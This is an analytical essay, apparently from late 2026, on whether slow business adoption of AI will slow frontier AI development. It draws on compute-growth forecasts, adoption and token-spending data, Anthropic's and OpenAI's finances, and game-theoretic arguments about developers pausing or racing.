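A thousandfold gain in effective compute would take about two and a half years at the original rate, just under four with the slower growth of compute, and a little over six if compute did not grow at all. Frozen compute is a harsher assumption than frozen spending, because chips improve and the same budget buys more computing power each year.

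These percentages rest on the assumption that researchers can improve algorithms just as quickly with fewer chips, which is probably false. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new training method works, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI expects a slowdown in compute to make new algorithms harder to find, because researchers would run fewer experiments or smaller ones.

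In the extreme case, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as the growth of compute. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, its logarithmic growth rate would fall to 43% of what it was (ln 2 / ln 5). Algorithms would then improve about 1.6-fold a year, and overall progress would run at 43% of its old pace. Progress would stop if compute stopped growing. In an intermediate case, half of algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way, and the other half depends on research effort, which keeps growing as before.

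| What algorithmic progress depends on | Pace if compute grows 2x a year and not 5x | Pace if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort only | 66% | 41% |
| Half research effort, half compute for experiments | 55% | 20% |
| Compute for experiments only | 43% | 0% |

Only the bottom right-hand cell would clearly be a stall. It requires both that developers stop adding computing power and that nobody can improve algorithms without more of it. In the other cases capabilities keep rising, although at 20% of the old pace it might take years to be sure that they are.

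Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what the assumption in the bottom row would mean for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They adopt the assumption because they find it plausible and because it simplifies the mathematics. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the compute used in training and *A* the gain from better algorithms. For *A* they use an equation that economists apply to the production of ideas:

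d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *E* is the compute available for experiments, λ is how much extra compute helps, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This growth rate can stay constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ. Algorithms therefore end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. With compute growing as fast as it has, they approach that rate within months.

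Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so both parts of effective compute grow faster or slower together. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and computing power each grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, that requires that a given percentage increase in effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons.

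Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models whose members share nearly the same training methods but differ in how much compute went into them. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, though the largest models fell somewhat below the line. But the Llama models were all trained on the same data, so the balance between data and model size varied. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using, for each model, the least compute that could have reached its training error, and the figure rose to 95%. They call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, and other theories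 would also predict a straight line.

They then combined the model with OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which imply growth near the old rate until about 2028 and slower growth after that. With these projections, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability later, so more of the progress has to happen during the slow years. OpenAI presumably didn't expect weak adoption when it made its projections. Weak adoption would start the slowdown earlier and delay milestones that this forecast barely changes.

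The exact dates deserve little weight, because the proportionality comes mostly from the assumption about experiments. Compute, research staff and budgets all grew quickly between 2019 and 2025, so the trend alone can't show which of them lengthened the time horizons. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also let research labour contribute, and the main result holds if labour slows along with compute. This is plausible, since a developer short of money would probably stop hiring too, but less so if AI does a growing share of the research. The model also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. METR later found that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which also counts against strict proportionality.

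In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and developers to make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. It also thought AI research would probably be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours. The best models were approaching that level by April 2026.

The same paper shows that a twofold slowdown would delay progress far more than a twofold measurement error would change the forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. With one doubling every 218 days, a model would reach a horizon of one month of work about 4.8 years after o1's release. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take 9.6 years. If METR had instead overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would be only 218 days later.

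### Learning from use

Customers also show developers where a product fails, which is the point in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) most directly relevant to the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, and split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a talk at a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

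| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | AI code editors | Studies comparing people with and without the tool | Unreliable performance and last-mile problems |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
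| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The later stages can hold up the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. The work behind Waymo's cars has taken some 20 years, because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. At one point the cars crowded into a car park and honked at one another in the middle of the night, a fault that engineers would be unlikely to think of simulating.

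Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other fields to resemble driving. The health-software company Epic had a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Much of what employees know about their work is not written down, and companies keep other knowledge secret. New scientific or social knowledge may require experiments on people, which more chips cannot speed up. If each round of improvement depends on lessons from the previous one, slow adoption delays every round.

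In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow social effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so their argument is not a prediction that capabilities will stall. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users, because their thesis does not depend on a single weak release or breakthrough. The speed limit on innovation is a separate claim about development, so someone can accept that hospitals and law firms will change slowly and still doubt that developers must wait for them.

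Developers can also try to increase adoption themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. Offering a feature is not enough to get people to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

### Could developers learn without customers?

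Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, raised the main objection to Narayanan's thesis in their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She suggested that developers might train models on games, code, simulations and their own internal work, where data is easy to collect. If the resulting skills transferred to messier tasks, a model could be competent at those tasks before anyone used it outside the laboratory. Narayanan agreed that such transfer, or convincing simulations, would count heavily against his thesis, but in 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone would make agents reliable. He also stressed the consequences of errors. A tool that drafts a research report can be useful despite its mistakes, but a shopping agent's mistakes waste the user's money.

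Newman adds some replies that believers in fast progress might make. They could argue that software is easier than most work to learn in a laboratory, and that an AI might pick up general skills while becoming superhuman at coding. AI might also adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to reorganise them. Even if most firms hesitated, a few bold ones could adopt AI quickly and beat their competitors. Newman considers some of the believers' larger claims plausible but speculative.

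AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and will emerge capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor propose irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks that lie outside the system, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

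Weak adoption seems to slow progress on work in which errors have serious consequences and success is hard to check. It has much less effect on code and mathematics, which a model can practise without customers. In METR's November 2026 tests, models improved rapidly on some tasks but produced no useful designs for new AI evaluations. These results fit that difference, but they would also fit if skills do transfer to open-ended work after a delay of a year or two.

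AI research involves both kinds of work, since it combines a great deal of coding with judgements about which experiments should get the chips. Developers can practise both in-house, where their researchers use each new model every day, notice its failures and can correct them in the next one, whatever outside customers do. Internal use therefore replaces some of the feedback that would be lost through weak adoption, but none of the revenue.

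Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could look inside the companies and saw AI systems rising to the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR found that AI at Anthropic was mostly assisting people with research, which is well short of what Cotra described.

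## Is adoption slow, and has that cut spending on frontier models?

How slow adoption looks depends on whether it is measured by the number of customers or by their spending. More than half of the American businesses in one large sample were paying for AI by October 2026, but 1% of them accounted for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the group. The developers' income therefore depends more on how much a few firms spend than on how many use AI.

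### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has the most representative figures on how many businesses use AI. It surveys about 1.2 million businesses of all sizes in rotation and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The survey counts every firm equally, so a bakery that used a chatbot once counts as much as a bank with thousands of programmers using AI.

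Rewording the survey question changed this figure more than eight months of adoption did. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods and services", so a firm that used it only for marketing or bookkeeping could reasonably answer no. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share of firms reporting AI use rose almost at once from about 10% to about 18%.

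Ramp, which issues corporate cards to some 70,000 American businesses, measures AI adoption from payments, while the Census Bureau relies on survey answers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, reports that 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI in October, one percentage point more than in September. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, so the index probably overstates adoption in the country as a whole, as Inc. Russia (2026) points out. But it also misses firms whose staff use only free versions.

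Workers report using AI more than the Census figures suggest. When Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 employed Americans in autumn 2025, about 12% said they used AI at work every day, a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. Large firms employ more people and tend to use AI more, which explains part of the difference. The manager who fills in the government form may also not know that colleagues use AI in a browser.

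By all three measures, AI has reached many workplaces but is not routine in most of them. New customers are also arriving more slowly. After a gain of only 0.62 points in September, Kharazian wrote that it felt like "the top of the S-curve", the point at which most of the likely buyers have already bought. Ramp expects further growth to come mainly from customers using AI more intensively.

### A false alarm in 2025

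A year earlier, the same kind of evidence had suggested that demand was running out. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which Mint republished, used Census results released on 20 November 2025 to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. The drop was sharp at firms with more than 250 people. The Economist called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Ramp's index barely moved between August and October 2025, and Ramp had already reported a plateau that it thought raised questions about future funding.

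Developers' revenue then multiplied. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to investor documents that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) described. Monthly spending on AI among Ramp's customers quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026 (Ramp, 2026), although Ramp's adoption index was flat for part of that period.

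The adoption figures may have been accurate, but they measured only how many firms used AI, not how much they used it. A programmer who moved from asking a chatbot questions to running a coding agent could increase a firm's bill many times over without changing the firm's answer to the Census Bureau. Anthropic also won new customers, and its share of Ramp businesses grew from 24.4% early in 2026 to 44.8% in October. That share less than doubled, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about three and a half times between the first quarter and the third. Most of the revenue growth probably came from customers who spent more.

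This episode shows that flat adoption is poor evidence of falling revenue. One episode can't show that breadth of adoption never matters, though, and breadth may matter more once the heaviest users stop increasing their budgets. By autumn 2026 the pattern had reversed, with the number of customers still rising slowly while spending hardly grew.

### How much they spend

Developers bill businesses largely by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Token spending by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July 2026 and then only 1.5% over August and September, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Ramp's measure of AI spending rose another 1.65% in October. Customers used more tokens throughout, but prices fell almost as fast as usage grew.

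Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) records that the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. In October, the average price was 21% lower than a month earlier. OpenAI halved the price of two models in September, and Anthropic also made large cuts. Customers learned to economise by limiting what employees could spend and sending simpler requests to cheaper models.

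Lower prices need not mean lower revenue. Suppose that usage *Q* responds to price *P* according to

*Q* ∝ *P*^(−ε), so that spending *P* × *Q* ∝ *P*^(1−ε).

If ε is greater than 1, a price cut raises usage enough to increase total spending. This is called the "Jevons paradox", after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's consumption of coal. Optimists about AI revenue have relied on it whenever prices fell. In October, prices were 21% lower and spending was 1.65% higher, which implies about 29% more usage and an ε of about 1.07. The extra usage offset the price cuts but added very little to total spending.

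The true response to price was probably weaker than that, because some of the extra usage would have come anyway. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no developer changes its prices. A single month is also a short period to base an estimate on. TechCrunch reported that token spending was 8.9% higher on 23 October than on 23 September, so moving the window by a week changes the result considerably.

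Ramp has also changed its view of the August dip. It first thought holidays might explain part of it, since engineers were away, but ruled that out in October because token volumes had kept rising. Ramp may have been too pessimistic before, though. Its *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* cites confident forecasts that spending would level off as tokens became cheap, and reports that its customers' average monthly token spending instead grew 13-fold.

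Ramp worries most about the newest and most expensive models. In its first month, Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which most firms evidently found good enough. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* concludes that Fable 5 revealed an upper limit to what businesses would pay. According to Inc. Russia, employees of AI developers have said that a company can recover much of the cost of training a model in the first weeks after release. That becomes harder if customers are slow to adopt flagship models.

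The evidence since then is mixed. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that new releases were not lifting the price of AI. But their share of spending, which matters more for developers' income, rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October. Customers seem to be reserving expensive models for work that justifies the price.

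### Who does the spending

The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October. The top 10% spent $801 and the median firm $16.32. Venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services dominate the top 1%, so a bad year for start-up funding could cut many of their budgets at once.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar figures. It found that the typical Fortune 500 company spent well under $100 a year per employee, and that even many technology-minded ones spent less than $2,000. If these companies came to spend like today's heaviest users, demand would grow a great deal. Kharazian doubts that all of them will. Software firms and banks have an obvious use for coding agents, but a medical practice or a car dealership may never need to spend thousands of dollars a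 month on each employee.

The estimates for the top 1% are also shaky. Ramp first put their July spending at $7,400 per employee, then at almost $8,000, and then at $9,873 after it added more AI vendors. These revisions are about as large as the changes in spending that made news. But every version shows a drop in August, and the group's spending passed its July peak in October.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, though they spent less than in early summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Ramp expects support teams to choose quick, cheap models over the ones that earn developers the highest margins.

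Agents that work without supervision could change all this, because they don't get tired and a firm can run as many as it can afford. Ramp's economists looked for them by checking which days of the week businesses used tokens. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh (14%) of the week's usage. Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that republishes news, reports from their note that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Ramp concludes that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use its customers pay for.

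This seems to conflict with data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models. In August, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens there, on a seven-day average, while people used 1.4 trillion. But Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* notes that over 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, meaning that the agent was rereading earlier text at a much lower price. Both findings can be true, because an agent that a programmer starts in the morning and checks after lunch counts as agent traffic but still runs during office hours. So agents already do much of the work, but AI spending still depends on how many hours people have to oversee it.

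Spending may be recovering. Ramp's latest weekly figures show that in the week to 15 November, token spending was 12% higher than a month earlier and volume was 27% higher. If that continues, the flat months from August to October will look like a pause after an unusually strong July. Three months is too short a period to settle the question.

### Why firms hold back

The simplest reason is that many firms can't tell what they get for their money. Uber used up its 2026 budget for Anthropic's coding agent by April, and in May its chief operating officer said the link between AI use and finished features "is not there yet". *Return on Tokens (ROT)*, in the investor's newsletter Not Boring, treats this as the moment when other companies started to question their own bills. The bills are also hard to forecast. An agent rereads everything it has done so far before each new step. Researchers at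 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that it is extremely difficult to predict how many a given task will use (*DigDig*, 2026).

A firm that expects AI to pay off may still have good reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm's choice between deploying AI now, running a limited pilot, and waiting for the next generation. In the model, the firm can't recover the cost of installing a system, and a system built around today's models captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements unless the firm rebuilds it.

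Suppose a system costs 1.5 to install and earns 1 in the first period. The next generation of AI will be twice as good, ρ is 0.2, and money later is worth as much as money now. A firm that deploys immediately earns 1 and then 1.2, for a profit of 0.7. A firm that waits earns 2 in the second period, for a profit of 0.5, so deploying immediately is better. If the next generation will instead be three times as good, deploying immediately yields a profit of 0.9 and waiting yields 1.5. The firm now does better to wait, even though faster progress has made AI more valuable.

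A pilot can be better than deploying immediately or waiting. If it costs 0.3 and teaches the firm enough to earn 20% more from a later system, it yields 1.8 in the second case. Uncertainty also favours waiting and pilots, since both let the firm back out if the new models perform worse than expected. A firm that can easily swap one model for another has less reason to delay. With ρ at 0.8, immediate deployment in the second case yields 2.1, more than waiting or running a pilot.

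Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of the model. A company whose rivals are already cutting costs with AI may not be able to wait through another year of pilots. Still, the model helps explain how nearly every large firm can be trying AI while few depend on it.

Security can produce a similar result by a different route. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes a "deployment paradox" in which a firm uses less AI when the AI gets better. More capable systems are most useful when they can read more of the firm's data and take more actions on their own. If the firm can't limit that access, a hacker who takes over such a system can do more damage. Choi writes the firm's profit as

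(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*.

Here α is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm has prepared its workflows, and *d* is its spending on security. The first two terms are the gain in productivity minus the growing cost of reorganising work. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a successful attack, which rises with deployment and falls with spending on security. The damage from an attack is λαθ, where λ is high if the firm's controls are poor or its data is sensitive.

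Whenever λθ is greater than 1, it pays to spend α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. Substituting this into the profit gives the best level of deployment:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Productivity grows in proportion to capability, while the security burden grows with its square root, so the burden dominates at first. A firm with μ = 4 and λ = 4 should deploy 2 units of AI at a capability of 1, but only 1 unit at a capability of 4. Deployment returns to 2 units at a capability of 9 and rises to 5 at 16. Profit follows the same pattern, so this firm would rationally refuse an upgrade from 1 to anything below 9. If better controls bring λ to 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment.

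The argument depends on the assumption that more capable systems get wider access. Choi says this describes some firms, and notes that a firm can avoid the problem by giving each system only the permissions its task requires. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 74% of organisations reported giving agents more privileges than necessary. That fits the assumption, but it doesn't show that access grows with capability.

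Both models are theoretical. They show that hesitation can be sensible, but not how much of the actual hesitation has these causes. Firms that declined Fable 5 may have feared for their data, expected something better in six months, or found it too expensive. Still, the models point to a difficulty for developers, who usually hope that the next AI model will revive demand. A better AI model gives some customers a reason to postpone adoption, at least until it is so much better that it overcomes their objections.

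### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files before listing shares in the United States. Until then, outsiders had mostly seen run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year and so can be far higher than the revenue a fast-growing company has booked. The table uses figures from the filing, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and quarterly figures that Anthropic gave investors.

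| Period | Booked revenue, $ billion | At a yearly rate, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 19 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 46 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.8 | 67 |

Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). It booked only $4.6 billion in 2025 because it had earned much less in the early months. The run rates agree quite well with booked revenue. If the run rate grew from 4 to 9 at a constant percentage rate, it averaged (9 − 4) / ln(9/4), or about $6.2 billion a year, which would bring in $3.1 billion over the six months. Anthropic booked $3.4 billion in the second half of 2025. PitchBook (2026) gave a run rate of $47 billion around the middle of 2026, which is also very close to four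 times second-quarter revenue.

Growth has slowed, though from a very high rate. Revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 45% from the second to the third. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) attributes the third-quarter figure to Business Insider. The 45% rise is consistent with Ramp's flat August and September. If other customers behaved like Ramp's, the jump in July would have raised revenue for the whole quarter, even with no growth afterwards. The fourth quarter will be more informative because it has no such jump at its start.

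The filing's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor measure of the business, because about $72 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic's rising valuation had made its convertible notes and similar obligations more expensive on paper. The operating loss was $693 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, but revenue had grown 14-fold.

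OpenAI has published no comparable filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The company has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If so, even after a flat autumn it will enter 2027 well above its 2026 average, and part of the forecast growth has already happened. The rest requires customers to keep spending more.

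These sums are small compared with what investors will eventually need. JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that the AI industry would need about $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely, to give a 10% return on the investments expected up to 2030. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter matches the third, it and OpenAI will together take in about $85 billion in 2026, or 13% of that. Other companies also sell AI, so the industry's total is higher, but adding up their revenue could count the same money twice, as when Anthropic pays Google for computing power.

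The two developers' combined revenue would have to double almost three more times to reach $650 billion. Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in one quarter in early 2026, so this isn't absurd, but few companies of any kind have sales on that scale. PitchBook calculated that to justify the $965 billion valuation it had reached before its flotation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40 to 50%. By the same reasoning, its $1.5 trillion valuation at flotation would require revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion from Anthropic alone.

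### Investors are still paying

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. They use the resulting computing power themselves or rent it to developers. In October, Meta was also aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

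Technology shares fell around the world in October as investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off quickly enough. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company shared some of its finances with them. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), which reports this from Reuters, also mentions higher borrowing costs, so weak demand for AI is only one possible reason for the fall.

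Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising more than $100 billion in the largest flotation on record (Sky News Arabia, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so part of that money didn't go to the company. But Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A developer with that much money can pay for several years of computing at its 2026 rate, even if sales disappoint.

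However, Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its annual revenue. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) reports about $417 billion in minimum payments, mostly for computing equipment, data centres and cloud services. That is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Other reports based on the filing and its drafts give totals between $265.6 billion and more than $600 billion, apparently because they count different agreements and periods.

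Anthropic warns in the filing that much of its income depends on how much customers choose to use its models, while many of its own commitments last for years. More than 11,900 customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of its revenue in the first half, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Businesses have told Ramp that large customers' contracts often include discounts but rarely commit them to unusually high spending. Slow adoption could therefore hurt Anthropic quickly, because customers can cut their token budgets next month and Anthropic would still be bound by its data centre commitments.

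OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December it had lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still hadn't filled the round, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). Investors compared its operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter with Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, although in September Altman had already ruled out a 2026 listing, saying the company needed more time for safety work. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, adds that some investors were tired after several very large rounds, or wanted to see Anthropic's price first.

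The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete its funding round but had already closed a first part, worth about $11 billion, on 6 November. The new valuation is nearly 50% higher than the $852 billion of March, when investors committed $122 billion. The $122 billion would cover roughly nine quarters of losses at the current rate, though those losses include payments in shares, which use no cash, and leave out much of what OpenAI has promised to spend on computing power. Investors seem to have become more selective about which developers they fund, without losing interest in the field.

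By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly said that it cut or cancelled a training run because customers were buying too little. The interruptions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that year were related to safety. A developer could have cut a run without saying so, since developers rarely disclose how large a run they had planned, but Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing quickly in the latest accounts. Under its agreements, suppliers will deliver some of the additional capacity only between 2028 and 2031. If customers' spending stays flat, Anthropic would probably cut those later orders first.

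## Why would developers hold back, and what stops them?

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work on new models in the second half of 2026, although they still had paying customers and interested investors. Their leaders fear that AI is advancing faster than people are learning to control it. They also say one company can do little about this alone, because its rivals would carry on.

### The reasons developers give

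In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving developers the option of a pause that each of them could verify, but it didn't offer to stop alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, describes the company's promise at the time as applying only if every rival slowed down too. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei gave two essays nearly the same title that autumn.

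Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that people must remain able to direct AI systems as those systems become more capable. Outlook Business reports that he warned of an "alien intellect" that could eventually exceed human capabilities. He gave a more specific reason in November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After one upgrade, the models began solving, one after another, questions that Pachocki and his colleagues had long thought about. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would also speed up work on monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), but he doubts that this work could keep up.

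Mathematics may be a poor guide here because, unlike a proof, research on pretraining requires experiments that occupy thousands of chips. Pachocki acknowledges this difference but points out that researchers in his field have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

Amodei's first essay, on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside the companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. His second, on 30 November, argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks because it had decided they needed better alignment and security than it could then provide.

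Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits could be enormous. He also believes that Anthropic can build it safely and would stop if it no longer could. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would notice in time that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. Authoritarian states would then be pausing too, so Amodei would have only his other two arguments for opposing it.

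Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, makes a more general case for what he calls capability restraint. He argues that each generation of AI has to be safe enough for people to build the next one without disaster, and that safety work takes time even when AI does most of it. Some opponents of restraint accept that humanity could realistically face situations it would survive only by slowing down, and Carlsmith says their plan for those situations amounts to dying.

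Above all, he wants people to have the option of slowing down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He also takes seriously the risks of doing so. An international regime could concentrate power in whoever runs it, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. A badly run slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power or better methods that developers start using all at once when the limit ends. He disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research to work almost entirely on restraint.

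Carlsmith describes two ways a company can hold back on its own. It can "burn a lead", which means spending its head start on safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Neither gives the world much time. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. If a company drops out, its competitors still pose the danger it was worried about.

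### When racing pays

A small game shows why companies that would all prefer a slower race may not get one. Companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A's payoff is 4 for racing and 3 for slowing. If B races, A's payoff is 1 for racing and 0 for slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

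Now suppose that a company racing alone might cause a disaster that hurts both, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, so once both companies are slowing, neither has a reason to race. But if B races, A still gets more by racing, so once both are racing, neither has a reason to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

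In this second game, A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A believes that B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Slowing is better only if *q* is above one half. Slowing is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If four rivals decide independently and a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, A must consider each of them at least 84% likely to slow, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

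Carlsmith thinks AI may resemble a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, and gives a hypothetical example with two countries. If your country rushes to build superintelligence and the other doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones each country would have imposed.

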